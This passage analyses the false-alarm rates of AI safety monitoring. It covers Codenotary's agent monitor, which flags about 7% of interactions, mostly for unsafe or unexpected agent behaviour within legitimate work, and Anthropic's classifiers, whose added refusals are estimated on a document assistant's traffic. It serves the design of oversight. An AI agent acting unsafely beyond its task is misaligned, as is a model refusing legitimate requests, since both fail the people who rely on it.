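Comparable figures for language-model systems come mostly from companies that sell monitoring. One of them, Codenotary, says its AgentMon product monitors more than three million AI-agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, or 210,000, according to Techzine. Codenotary says most of these involved unsafe or unexpected behaviour within legitimate work, not malware or outside attacks. It does not report precision, so the number of correct alarms is unknown. If one interaction in 1,000 were harmful, as in the document assistant, at most 3,000 of the 210,000 alarms could be correct, a precision of 1.4%.

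Anthropic has published figures for its deployed content classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers. The company's 2025 paper reports that they increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For a 2026 successor, the company reports a refusal rate of 0.05%. On the document assistant's 300,000 daily requests, these figures would mean about 1,140 extra refusals a day with the first system and 150 refusals a day with the second. Some refusals were presumably justified, so the false-alarm rates should be lower. The newer system also works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic, and one that needs more examines only the suspicious exchanges.
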